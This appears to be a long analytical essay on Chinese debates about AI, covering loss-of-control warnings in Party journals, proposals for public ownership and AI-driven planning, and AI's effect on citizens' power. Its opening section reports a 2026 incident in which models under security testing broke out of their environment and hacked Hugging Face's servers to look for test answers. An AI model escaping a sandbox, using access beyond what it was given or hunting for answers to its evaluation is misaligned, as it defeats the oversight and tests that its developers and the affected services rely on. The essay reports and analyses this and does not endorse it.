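An incident in July 2026 gave people who worried about control a much better example than blackouts or paperclips. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could find and exploit security flaws. It had relaxed the models' safety restrictions but had not given them direct internet access. The models broke out of the test environment, inferred that the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and hacked into its servers to look for it.

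Zhong Yan, writing on *Qiushi*'s website on 24 July, compared the models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong said the models had no malice and were only trying to finish their task. The article's main lesson was that an AI can act unsafely even if everything it says is safe, since an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small actions into a route its designers never imagined.

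Small risks also add up over a long task. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing a boundary at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The incident fits the mechanism that Yao and Xue described, in which a system treats a restriction as an obstacle. It doesn't show that the models wanted power or had become self-aware. Zhong quoted Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people lose control of AI completely. Zhong also quoted the French computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people regarded the risk as real, then criticised American policy for putting too little emphasis on safety and European policy for holding back innovation. Zhong wrote that the answer was certainly not to stop developing AI.

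### The charge of fearmongering

In early September, several researchers at the American company Anthropic warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity. Chinese officials rebuffed what they saw as "fearmongering", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. By Thorbecke's account, his first concern was social stability, which deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could ruin. His second was cyberattacks that make it easier to collect sensitive and personal information. Chen also wrote about people losing control of AI, but he put these two dangers first and didn't mention human extinction.

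His priorities make sense for a security minister. Deepfakes and data theft are already happening, he will get the blame if they cause unrest, and police and censors know roughly how to respond. But this doesn't make loss of control less likely, and an AI system that is good at manipulating public opinion for a foreign government would also be good at doing so for its own ends.

Others think American companies have a motive to warn of catastrophe. He Yi, in a July essay for the magazine *South Reviews*, argued that Silicon Valley stokes fear of an AI apocalypse to strengthen its own claim to be the "swordholder", the person in Liu Cixin's science fiction who alone holds the power to destroy two worlds. If AI is terribly dangerous, the companies can say that only responsible people like themselves should have it. He Yi added that Hugging Face had first asked a leading American company's model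 for help with the July attack, but the model refused. Hugging Face then turned to Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

This is a good reason to be suspicious of companies that ask for a monopoly on safety grounds, but a weaker reason to dismiss the September warnings. One of the researchers, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, so he was unlikely to be promoting their products. He Yi also considered the danger real, warning in the same essay that frontier models could now plan their own route to a goal and affect real systems.

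The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* also reported the Anthropic researchers' fears without rebutting them. Its 10 September report, translated by Cowhig, ran under a headline about a "doomsday warning". The paper belongs to *People's Daily* and is usually quick to mock American panics.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November, *Qiushi* published an essay on the challenges of governing AI internationally. The byline, Qing Yuan (青原), gives no job title or institution. It may be a pen name, which Party publications often use for staff articles. If so, the essay is closer to the journal's own opinion than a professor's guest article would be, but it can't be attributed to a particular official.

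The passage that attracted attention is a single sentence, in a paragraph about dangers that cross borders. Qing Yuan first lists faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on cities' water and power systems, and military command systems that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Then comes something "even more alarming", in three steps:

- Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints.
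- During an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect.
- This might even create major risks that threaten human survival.

Only the first of these is a claim about the present. Qing Yuan gives no example, but the July break-out is the obvious candidate. The other two are possibilities, and Qing Yuan does not estimate how likely they are.

The context suggests that 智能爆发 here means an intelligence explosion. Earlier in the essay, Qing Yuan calls AI a technology that can improve itself and says that advanced agents already show signs of "continuous self-evolution". A burst of new products alone wouldn't explain why AI might develop goals of its own. However, *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that some Chinese readers think the term means only a "burst" of intelligence. Their reading has some support,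 because Chinese writers also use a more literal term for an intelligence explosion, 智能爆炸, as the columnist Yu Huashen did in August when summarising Western arguments about AI that automates its own research.

The remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan recommends:

- better tools for detecting risks, tracing software flaws and identifying deepfakes, with open-source sharing of the technology
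- flexible rules that suit each country, alongside firm red lines, early warning and emergency plans
- computing power, training and simple AI applications for developing countries
- cooperation that begins with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

Few of these measures would stop a frontier model from escaping. The essay calls for red lines but doesn't say which abilities would cross them or who would enforce them. Cooperation on disaster relief might build trust, but slowly. Qing Yuan complains elsewhere in the essay that international talks on a single standard can take years while AI changes daily.

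The essay also does not call for slower development. Qing Yuan wants innovation and risk control to advance together, and says that technology has been advancing faster than governance. Qing Yuan considers closing this gap only by speeding up governance, not by slowing down the technology. One possible reason is that a worldwide slowdown could keep China behind the United States, whose export controls the essay condemns without naming the country.

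### A shift in the Party's thinking, or one article?

Matt Sheehan, who studied how Chinese ideas become regulations, calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Jacquesthibs also gives a more cautious reading, in which the essay expresses the journal's view and doesn't signal a change in policy.

Other official texts from 2026 help to decide between them, including an article by Yang Jianlei in *Red Flag Manuscripts* (*Qiushi*'s sister magazine), a Xinhua commentary on Xi's speech to the World AI Conference, and a *People's Daily* article by Wei Liang on the same speech.

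| Date in 2026 | Writer | Position on losing control |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Yang Jianlei, *Red Flag Manuscripts* | AI is a tool with no mind of its own, and panic about machines replacing people comes from not understanding it |
| 17 July | Xinhua commentator | AI should be a trusted tool and stay "safe and controllable"; no mention of human survival |
| 24 July | Zhong Yan, *Qiushi* website | The risk looks increasingly real; a threat to human survival appears as Elon Musk's opinion |
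| 20 August | Wei Liang, *People's Daily* | AI that decides and acts for itself could challenge people's leading position |
| 13 September | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Social stability and data security come first; no mention of human extinction |
| 16 November | Qing Yuan, *Qiushi* | AI might threaten human survival, stated in the writer's own voice |
| 27 November | *Qiushi* website | The same passage again, word for word |

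*Qiushi*'s website had treated loss of control as a serious concern since July, months before Qing Yuan's sentence appeared. The main change by November was that the threat to human survival was no longer attributed to a foreigner. When the website's editors condensed the essay on 27 November, eleven days after it appeared, they cut the remedies but kept the warning, which they could easily have dropped.

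But the same two editors, Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming, worked on both the July article and the November reprint, so the website's interest in the subject may come largely from a small team. In June, the sister magazine had warned that exaggerated ideas about AI could lead to strategic mistakes. Because officials repeat approved phrases so faithfully, a real change of line would probably be easy to spot, as the words about human survival would appear in a speech by Xi, a Politburo readout or a ministry's rules.

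The most likely explanation is that human survival is now an acceptable subject for Party journals, but that the leadership hasn't adopted a position on it. That would still help scientists like Zeng, who can now quote *Qiushi* when they ask officials for money or stricter tests.

### Controllable by whom?

Almost every official text on AI demands that it be "controllable" (可控), but the word covers at least three different things.

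The first is human control over machines. Qing Yuan and Zhong Yan both want AI to remain "always under human control", a phrase Xue's committee had already used in its 2021 ethical norms. Yao means this kind of control when he worries about systems that nobody can switch off.

The second is Chinese control over technology. Yang wants an AI industry that is 自主可控, which roughly means "independent and controllable". The danger here is dependence on foreign chips.

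The third is the Party's control over what AI tells people. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require it to uphold "core socialist values". The Jamestown Foundation (2025) notes that the internet regulator's AI safety framework lists threats to social stability alongside the danger that someone could use AI to seize "discourse power", the ability to set the terms of public debate. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

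A system can satisfy one meaning and fail another. A chatbot that never mentions the Tiananmen massacre of 1989 might still break out of a test environment, and one that shuts down whenever it is told to might answer every question about the Party truthfully. Developers can still use the same kind of training to teach a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes and to refuse political questions. Political obedience is harder to teach in one way because, as Colville points out in *The Party in the Machine*, the leadership's limits on public discussion keep changing.

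An AI with real empathy and a conscience, like the one Zeng describes, might protect people from a rogue system, but it might also refuse to help the police find a dissident. The Party would call that refusal a loss of control, though most people would count it as a success.

Party theorists would reply that there is no conflict, because the Party represents the people. Humanity as a whole can't hold an off switch, so some institution has to, and in China that would be a state body under Party leadership. Even if this answer is accepted, it doesn't explain who could stop the Party from misusing a system that obeys it perfectly.

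### A future that belongs to AI

Liu Cixin, who wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, thinks a future belonging to AI would still have meaning. He is a prominent exception in this debate, where most people assume that losing the world to machines would be a disaster.

The best argument for this is that people already care about a future they won't live to see. Parents don't think the world becomes pointless when their children take over, even if the children are very different from them. AI that learned from human books and went on discovering things could be a similar successor, and could survive in places where human bodies can't.

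The comparison fails if the machines feel nothing, because a galaxy full of efficient factories would have little value with nobody there to enjoy anything. Nobody, including Liu, knows whether AI can have experiences. Even if it can, a meaningful future for the successors wouldn't excuse killing their predecessors, so Liu's view works better as consolation than as a basis for policy.

Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, wrote in a Party theory magazine in August that people obviously can't choose to submit to rule by AI, although it already surpasses them in logic. Intuition, morality, feeling and taste still set people apart, but Tang leaves open whether they always will. If AI one day has all of these, Liu's position becomes easier to accept.

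Tang worries more about what AI will learn from humans. Tang argues that AI mirrors human intelligence, so a world of deceit, plunder and war will show up in its thinking, and people need to treat each other better before they can expect a good relationship with it. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang goes further and warns against giving AI human values at all. Zeng hopes that AI will acquire empathy and altruism, but it would have to learn these from humans too.

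### What Xi and Trump agreed

Three days after Qing Yuan's essay appeared, Xi and President Donald Trump met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Their governments had agreed in September to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with the next session due in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

Jacquesthibs compares the two sides' accounts of the meeting. On 20 November, the day after it took place, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Beijing published only a short record with little added detail.

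The two accounts differ mainly in how much they commit each government to. The Americans described two agreements, one very vague and one fairly specific. Beijing's brief record leaves it freer to decide later what it agreed to. Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions but requires less, because a person can "stay involved" by taking two seconds to approve whatever target a machine proposes.

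If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders also ignored *Qiushi*'s advice to start with easy subjects. Qing Yuan had named military AI as an area where distrust between the great powers was blocking progress.

Unclear terms could also cause confusion. By late September, Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said on 26 September that it "attaches importance" to the new term. Three days later, Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in official documents in place of "artificial intelligence". Americans have puzzled for years over whether 通用人工智能 means a human-level machine or just versatile software. Chinese negotiators now have the same problem with an American term, because a US promise to put guardrails on "super intelligence" could refer to a machine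 that threatens human survival or to an ordinary chatbot.

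## AGI as an argument for public ownership and planning

Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University, thinks that whether people can control AI depends partly on who owns it. In a 2019 lecture, *人工智能让我们害怕什么？* ("What about AI frightens us?"), he said that machines get their values from the people who train them, and that the first principle of a capitalist society is self-interest. He argued that a machine that learned this principle would fight for its own interests, and that this would begin humanity's destruction. Feng is better known for his economic argument that AI makes private ownership unworkable even if no machine rebels.

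### Feng Xiang's case for nationalising AI

Feng set out the argument in 2018 in *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI spreads into every corner of life and replaces human labour, until industry "only produces joblessness".
2. The owners of the machines keep the gains. Feng expects an oligopoly of "data billionaires" who live on rents from their intellectual property.
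3. The owners won't share voluntarily. Google and Apple, he notes, have kept profits offshore to avoid tax.
4. People may put up with an unequal market while it gives most of them jobs. Once it doesn't, the state has to step in.
5. AI can allocate resources by analysing large amounts of data and responding to feedback, so the state no longer needs markets to tell it what to produce.
6. Society should therefore own AI, use it to plan the economy and share the wealth it creates.

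Feng compares advanced AI to nuclear and biochemical weapons, which he thinks only a strong, stable state can keep safe. He would bar individuals and private companies from possessing "any exclusive cutting-edge technology or core AI platforms". In the 2019 lecture, he added that companies were taking over rule-making. A phone user who taps "agree" accepts terms that no legislature has debated. He calls these terms "hard rules", like the railings that stop Chinese drivers from crossing into the wrong lane.

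Feng writes about AI in general, but the first step of his argument requires something close to AGI. If machines take over only driving and bookkeeping, drivers and bookkeepers can look for other work. Most people run out of other work only if machines are cheaper at nearly everything, including any new jobs that appear.

The conclusion also needs more support, because a government could tax the owners instead of replacing them. In Quillette's *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?*, the AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett and the ethicist Sean Welsh say that Feng offers a false choice between AI oligarchs and a one-party socialist state. They point out that British government spending has grown from less than a tenth of GDP in the 19th century to about a third, and that half of this spending goes on health, education and welfare. Feng could reply that companies which already avoid tax will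 get even better at avoiding it once they own the robots. Taxing them would be difficult, but a state strong enough to take over a company's AI should also be able to collect its taxes.

Feng assumes as well that the state would share the wealth fairly. Prabhat Katyayan Mishra, who reviewed Feng's book *Ego Alpha*, finds this naive.

### Kou Zonglai's three ways out

Kou Zonglai, an economist at Fudan University in Shanghai, reached a similar conclusion that year with a different argument. The title of Kou's essay, *AI已经到来，共产主义还会远吗？* (2018), means "AI has come, can communism be far behind?" and adapts a line by Shelley. Kou warns that the essay contains a lot of guesswork and says people can read it as science fiction if they like.

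In standard economics, better tools raise wages by making workers more productive. A woodcutter with a sharper axe cuts more wood, so the woodcutter's labour is worth more. Economists long believed that this kept labour's share of national income roughly constant. Kou argues that AI changes this because it does the work of labour, but the income goes to the owners of capital. More capital now means more robots, which compete with workers. No employer will pay a person more than a robot costs for the same task, so wages stop rising even as the economy grows.

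Kou sees three ways out for workers:

- They can innovate, doing what AI can't. Kou thinks this will work only for the exceptionally gifted.
- They can hide in small markets that AI's owners don't find worth entering, such as housekeeping, massage or personal training.
- They can work because they want to. If people enjoy a job enough to do it for very little, they might cost an employer less than a machine.

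The second refuge depends on AI's high fixed cost and low running cost. Suppose a massage robot costs 5 million yuan to develop and 50 yuan a session to run, while a person charges 150. The robot becomes cheaper only after 50,000 sessions, which might take a small town decades. But AGI would make this refuge much less safe, because if the same robot could also clean flats and coach runners, its owners could spread the development cost over all these markets.

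The third is Marx's description of communism, in which people are so productive that labour becomes "life's prime want". Kou used to find this hard to believe, since people are lazy and their desires have no limit, but now thinks AI might make it possible. People who love their work still need an income, though, and Kou expects AI eventually to cost less than the lowest wage a person can live on, so workers will need money from another source. Kou concludes that society can stay stable only if the whole people own AI and share its returns.

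Economists usually reply that earlier machines destroyed some jobs and created others. Kou answers with a version of an old philosophical story, in which a chicken learns that the bell always means food, until one Christmas the farmer rings it and reaches for a knife. The story shows that past experience can't settle whether AGI will create new jobs too, but it gives no reason to think that AGI won't.

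### Who could buy the output?

Who owns the machines and who can afford what they make are separate questions, as an example with made-up numbers illustrates. An economy produces 100 units of goods a year, of which workers earn 60 and the owners of capital earn 40. AI then replaces most of the workers, and total wages fall to 10 while output stays at 100.

| Arrangement | Wages | Transfer or dividend to workers | Workers can buy | Private owners can buy | State can buy |
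|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Private ownership | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Private ownership with a tax of 50 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Public ownership with a dividend of 50 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Public ownership with no dividend | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Total income is 100 in every row, so there is always enough income to buy the output. The common prediction that capitalism will collapse because robots don't buy anything comes true only if the owners don't spend all they earn. If they spend only 70 of their 90, 20 units go unsold and companies cut production. If they put the other 20 into new data centres, there is no shortage of demand and the economy can keep growing while workers live on a sixth of their old income, which would be terrible for most people.

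Workers do equally well under the tax and under public ownership with a dividend, but the two differ in who controls the other 40 and in what could go wrong. Private owners might lobby against the tax or move abroad. Officials might keep the dividend, as in the last row, and workers who depend on the state for most of their income would find it hard to object. Cai Fang's proposals for better welfare and the plans for a robot tax belong in the third row.

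Redistribution also gets easier if AI makes the economy larger. A transfer of 50 takes about 56% of the owners' income in the example. If output doubled to 200 while wages stayed at 10, the same transfer would take about 26%.

Richard Liu, founder of the online retailer JD.com and one of China's best-known businessmen, has moved between these rows. In an interview reported by China Banking News, he predicted that robots could bring about communism "in our generation", with the government distributing the wealth and all companies becoming state property. Longreads' *China's Communist Government Has a Strong Hold on Chinese Corporations* (2020) connects such remarks with the prosecution of other tycoons, so he may have been trying to protect himself. Zhang (2025) reports that by November 2025 Liu was proposing a one-hour working week and a 90% tax on technology monopolies. In the example, that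 rate would raise 81 of the owners' 90, nearly as much as nationalisation, but the owners would still run the companies. Liu has since promised to protect jobs, although The Next Web points out that JD.com has been one of the most aggressive users of warehouse robots in Chinese e-commerce.

Kou also expects more protectionism. If machines can make anything cheaply, customers become scarcer than workers, and governments will want to keep their country's customers for its own companies. Kou thinks China may be the last big country to grow rich on cheap labour, because India's real competitor will be AI.

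### Jack Ma and the return of planning

Neither Kou's argument nor the table requires central planning, since a state could own AI companies and let them compete. Feng's fifth step is a separate claim. In his lecture, he said that planning had failed because the technology was too backward, and that people might one day plan perfectly, taking everybody's needs into account.

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, had made the best-known version of this claim in 2016. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) quotes him at length. Ma expected planning to play an increasingly large role over the next three decades, because with enough data people might find the market's "invisible hand". He said he didn't mean Soviet-style planning, and that big data would "make the market smarter". His prediction could mean that the state will decide what to produce, or merely that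 companies like Alibaba will get better at predicting what people buy, which is a kind of planning supermarkets already do.

Economists have argued about the first kind of planning for a century. Wang and Li (2017), in *Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition*, retell the dispute from a Chinese Marxist point of view. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialists couldn't calculate rationally, because without markets they would have no prices to tell them what things cost. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error:

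1. A planning board sets a price for steel, and every factory has to use it in its accounts.
2. If factories order 120 tonnes and the mills make only 100, the price is too low.
3. The board raises the price until orders match supply, and does the same for everything else.

Critics said that this would take millions of equations and that conditions would change before anyone could solve them. In an essay published in 1967, two years after his death, Lange answered that an electronic computer would solve them in less than a second.

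Wang and Li want a "plan-oriented market economy" in which state companies run the big internet platforms and use the data to guide production. But they concede that a faster computer isn't enough without new institutions, and that the market economy is by far the most innovative system yet.

### Why more data might not be enough

Friedrich Hayek, a student of Mises, argued that the knowledge an economy needs doesn't exist in one place for planners to collect. Much of it is local, and people often can't put it into words. Companies don't know their costs until they produce something, and shoppers don't know what they want until they see what is on offer. The economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, whom Conversable Economist also quotes, say that Lange and his successors mistook this for a computation problem.

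The Chinese economist Xu Chenggang replies in detail to the new planners in *人工智能、工业革命与制度* ("AI, industrial revolution and institutions", 2018). Xu distinguishes hard data, which a machine can measure and transmit, from soft data, which it can't. An experienced investor's feeling about a young entrepreneur is soft data. So is the taste of wine, which is why the wine industry still pays panels of tasters.

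Some of Xu's examples are outdated. Xu thought that machines couldn't learn intuition, but AI systems have since proved theorems and matched human forecasters. Xu's other argument doesn't depend on the limits of AI. Data about what people want comes from their choices in markets, so a government that abolished markets would lose its source of data. A planner could still repeat last year's production, but would know very little about demand for a new product.

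Kou, who calls Ma half right and half wrong, makes a similar point as a paradox. Planners can learn something new from people's behaviour only if people aren't following the plan.

Both objections are strongest against a state that tells people what to consume. In Lange's model, people choose their own purchases and jobs, and a planner can learn a lot by putting a new product in shops and seeing who buys it. It is harder to see how this would work for inventions, because somebody has to risk a lot of money before there is anything to sell.

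Prices also give people a reason to act. Someone who spots a shortage can profit by fixing it, whereas a factory manager who reports spare capacity to a planner may just get a higher target. Xu says inventors often have no money of their own and depend on investors willing to lose theirs. Officials and banks can't easily replace those investors. People also hide the truth when honesty is dangerous. Xu blames the famine of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive to industrialise, partly on the failure to pass on information, and says the cause was institutional rather than technical.

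AGI might weaken this objection, as Xu partly concedes. In a factory with no people, planners would not have to motivate managers or workers, an advantage their predecessors never had. This assumes that AI systems have no goals of their own, which Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao doubt. Even then, the officials who command the machines would still have career incentives.

Some opponents of planning go too far. In its reply to Ma, the Mises Institute quotes the economist Joseph Salerno's view that even someone with all the knowledge in the world couldn't allocate resources without competitive prices. Boettke and Candela say almost the opposite, that anyone who assumes perfect knowledge in an unchanging economy has assumed the problem is already solved. Their view is more convincing, because the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed that a planner with complete data and a clear goal can calculate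 how much each scarce resource is worth.

A planner who has the data still has to define the goal. Xu says that AI does well at chess and air combat because winning is easy to define, and can run a company because the aim is profit. The aim of a national economy is everyone's welfare, which nobody can write as a formula. Bennett and Welsh likewise argue that people agree on goals only in the most general sense. Whether to spend 10 units on hospitals or pensions is a political dispute, and a better computer can only show more clearly what people would give up with each choice. Lange admitted that a planned economy could end up serving the tastes of its bureaucrats.

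Defenders of planning can reply that markets have a goal built in too, because they give more weight to people with more money. In the example, workers' spending falls from 60% of demand before AI to 10% afterwards. This is a good argument for redistribution. But once people have money, they can settle many disputes by buying different things, without a planner choosing for them.

China had already had this debate. *The (Im-)Possibility of Rational Socialism* (Weber, 2021) shows that Mises's challenge became relevant to the reformers who moved China towards markets between 1978 and 1992. More recently, the economists Justin Lin and Zhang Weiying spent two decades arguing over how far the state should steer industry (*Plan v market*, The Economist, 2016).

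The Chinese economist He Da'an took the idea of planning by AI seriously but has become more cautious about it. In 2018, He Da'an and Yang Yijun asked in *大数据时代政府宏观调控的思维模式* whether a government could use big data and AI to run a planned economy. In *市场型计划经济* (2023), He Da'an described a "market-type planned economy" as a distant prospect that would require companies to have complete information, and added that the article did not advocate planning. By July 2026, He Da'an and Li Huaizheng were arguing in *通用人工智能技术应用下的数字调节机制* that the "digital adjustment" now spreading through business is still essentially a market mechanism. They also examined how far AGI would extend it.

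### The Marxist revival

Chinese Marxists were writing about AI and ownership well before the current boom. In *无产阶级会沦为无用阶级吗?* ("Will the proletariat become a useless class?"), Jiang Hongqun responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that AI will create a "useless class" by arguing that this class will be the bourgeoisie. In *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* (2021), Liu Haijun argues that AI gives people more free time and wealth, but under capitalism they get unemployment and inequality instead, so only public ownership can resolve the contradiction. In *智能社会* (2021), Sun Weiping agrees that AI lays the material foundation for communism, but warns that communism won't arrive automatically.

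These ideas used to have little influence on economists. "Most of my colleagues pay only lip service to Marxism," a professor in a leading Chinese economics department told Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister. Two years later, in Pearls and Irritations' *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*, Varoufakis reports that AI has strengthened the minority who take Marxism seriously. He doesn't name his Chinese sources, so it is hard to know how many economists have changed their minds.

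Their theory starts from Marx's principle that only human labour creates economic value, while machines pass on the value of the labour that went into building them. As machines replace workers, profits shrink, and investors move their money into land and property. Varoufakis calls this a "rent trap", and says that China came close to one when the property developer Evergrande collapsed. His sources think that AI offers China a way out. If AI and robots cut the labour needed for everything to almost nothing, goods will become extremely cheap, and people can have plenty without anyone making much profit. American companies couldn't survive on such low profits, in their view, but the Chinese state can accept them and pass on the gains as cheap goods.

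AI poses a problem for Marx's theory of value, and Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that the technology at first seems to contradict it. The owners in the example collect 90 units of real goods although hardly anyone works for them. Marxists can answer that the goods are still useful even if they contain little "value" in Marx's sense. But prices wouldn't fall to zero just because labour wasn't needed. Land, electricity, minerals and chips would still be scarce, and their owners could charge more for them as demand grew. Full automation might make the rent trap worse unless the state owned or taxed those things too.

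Varoufakis also contrasts Chinese firms that automate factories with American ones that rent out software agents. This oversimplifies, since the Chinese firms Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax build agents as well.

At Fudan, where Varoufakis is a research fellow, the Marxist philosopher Wang Xingfu draws a very different lesson. In *AI时代的技术突破与风险反思* (March 2025), Wang praises DeepSeek for giving its models away, which makes AI affordable and weakens the American monopoly. But Wang wants people to improve the uses of AI rather than single-mindedly pursue AGI or superintelligence, and asks whether AGI is worth pursuing at all. Wang sees the dispute between Silicon Valley's accelerationists, who want as few limits on technology as possible, and effective altruists, who put safety first, as in some sense a dispute between capitalism and socialism, with caution on the socialist side. Wang also fears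 that politicians as well as technology oligarchs will misuse AI, a danger that public ownership wouldn't remove.

Chinese Marxists disagree on whether socialism is a reason to hurry towards AGI or to hold back. The subject has also spread beyond Marxist departments. The Tencent Research Institute, which belongs to one of China's largest private technology companies, has outlined its own political economy of AI. *构建中国人工智能经济学自主知识体系的思考与建议* (Hu Xiaopeng et al., 2026) calls for a distinctively Chinese economics of AI, partly to give China more say in the academic debate.

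Much of the practical advice is milder. In *智能经济治理* (March 2026), Liu Wei of Renmin University and Zeng Qingsong of Beijing's justice bureau worry about unclear ownership of data, monopolistic platforms and workers with the wrong skills. They recommend better data governance, competition policy and training, all of which leave private companies in place.

### China's private AI companies

Feng's theory fits awkwardly with China, the country he wants to lead the way, because private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot build many of its best AI models. Feng acknowledged in 2018 that Alibaba and Tencent were privately owned, but said that the state monitored them and that they didn't regard themselves as beyond social control.

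Ma's career shows that this is partly true. In November 2020, financial regulators halted the share listing of Ant, the payments company he founded, shortly after he criticised them, and he largely disappeared from public life. But in February 2025 the leadership brought him back, which UnHerd (2025) interprets as a sign that it wanted private technology companies to grow.

This kind of control doesn't solve Feng's original problem. A regulator can stop a company from listing its shares or publishing a banned text, but the profits still go to shareholders. In the example, China would remain in the second row, with 90 units for the owners and 10 for the workers, unless the government also taxed the companies heavily or owned a large part of them. The state's stake in DeepSeek is a small step towards ownership. If the state owned 20% of all the machines in the example, it would receive 18 units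 a year, well short of the 50 needed to restore workers' incomes.

Open models come closer to what Feng wanted, and they don't require nationalisation. He objected to "exclusive" technology and has long criticised strict intellectual property. When DeepSeek or Zhipu publishes a model, anyone can copy it, and the company can no longer charge for permission to use it. But running a model for millions of people takes expensive chips and data centres, and Alibaba can still charge for those.

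## AGI as a threat to citizens and self-government

Feng Xiang wants AI to be publicly owned. This would settle who receives the profits, but it wouldn't give citizens a way to overrule the owner. Several Chinese scholars fear that advanced AI will leave ordinary people with less power, whether a company or a state owns it. Some think people will stop using their own judgement, while others think governments and employers will stop needing people.

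### Zheng Yongnian's shepherd society

Zheng Yongnian is a political scientist at the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. His 2008 book on the Chinese internet, *Technological Empowerment*, concluded that the technology gave more power to both the government and society. He is less optimistic in *人工智能时代的社会秩序* ("Social order in the age of AI"), a 2025 article in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he says that AI still empowers people, but extremely unequally.

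His main worry is what he calls "artificial ignorance" (人工智残), the damage that people do to their own minds by using AI tools, and especially social media, without restraint. Writers on inequality usually worry about people who can't get a new technology. Zheng thinks that this harm works the other way round, because the people who use AI most will suffer most. He blames four features of the technology:

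| Feature | Zheng's explanation |
|---|---|
| Concentrated capability | A few large companies in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, have most of the technology. Regulators used to break up monopolies, but internet companies are hard to split. |
| Centralised control | Governments and platforms decide how people may use AI. Countries' fear of each other makes this hard to avoid. |
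| Monopolised commercial use | Online influencers with huge followings hold most of the attention and money, and will promote any belief that sells. |
| Scattered users | Everyone else is connected by screens but isolated in practice, and follows the influencers. |

According to Zheng, these features are producing a "shepherd society" made up of shepherds, sheepdogs and a flock. Both the Bible and the *Guanzi*, an ancient Chinese text on government, compare rulers to shepherds, who are supposed to treat the people well. Zheng thinks AI has been able to take the sheepdog's role because it is improving quickly, most people are becoming more foolish, and AI is destroying older institutions, such as elections, without replacing them. He then asks whether the dog might one day control the shepherd.

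Zheng points out that George Orwell and other dystopian novelists blamed governments for making people docile. Today, he says, investors, influencers and even intellectuals help to do it, and people enjoy being made docile.

He offers little evidence for the mental decline. Much of what he describes, including online mobs and loneliness, began before chatbots, and he cites no measurements of how well people think before and after using AI. But his political argument doesn't depend on this decline, because millions of people who can't organise may have little influence over a handful of companies and ministries, however well they think.

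### A remedy that strengthens the shepherd

Zheng wants governments to take the lead in solving the problem. They should define and punish irrational and hateful speech, make platforms remove it, and work with them to track it in real time using AI. He also wants a radical reform of education to teach people to reason and check what they read.

Zheng blames the shepherd society on four features, including centralised control, yet three of his four remedies would centralise control further. He argues that companies pursue private interests, whereas governments, despite their mistakes, have a public character. He also warns officials against "selective regulation", which would punish some extreme opinions and tolerate others, but he doesn't say who would stop an official who ignored the warning.

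An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI research, ethics, risk monitoring and supervision. Hung Chin-fu (2026), a political scientist at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, objects that the article says nothing about privacy, citizens' right to know or ways to challenge a decision. Hung concludes that the article's main purpose is to protect the regime.

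In *AI 时代的数智治理* (2026), Chen Yun of Fudan University describes a similar hierarchy but puts more trust in the public. Chen borrows the term "techno-feudalism" from Yanis Varoufakis and others. In this account, the big platforms are like feudal lords, sellers pay them rent, and users are serfs who supply data for nothing. A driver who switches ride-hailing apps has only changed lords. Chen hopes that consumers will force companies to behave better, as they did over labour and the environment, and also wants international regulation. But consumers have much less influence over a police force than over a company that needs their money, because they can't stop using the police.

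Zheng justifies his order of priorities by appealing to Thomas Hobbes, the 17th-century English philosopher who argued that people need an all-powerful state, a "Leviathan", to escape anarchy. Liberals such as John Locke later argued about how to make the state less despotic. Zheng suggests that the online world may also need a Leviathan first and democracy afterwards. But Europe's rulers often shared power because they needed taxes and soldiers and their subjects could demand something in return, not just because philosophers asked them to.

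### When a state no longer needs its people

The political theorist Zhang Xiaoyu thinks AI could remove this source of power. In his view, AI ends the economic need for most people, which weakens their claim to a share of power.

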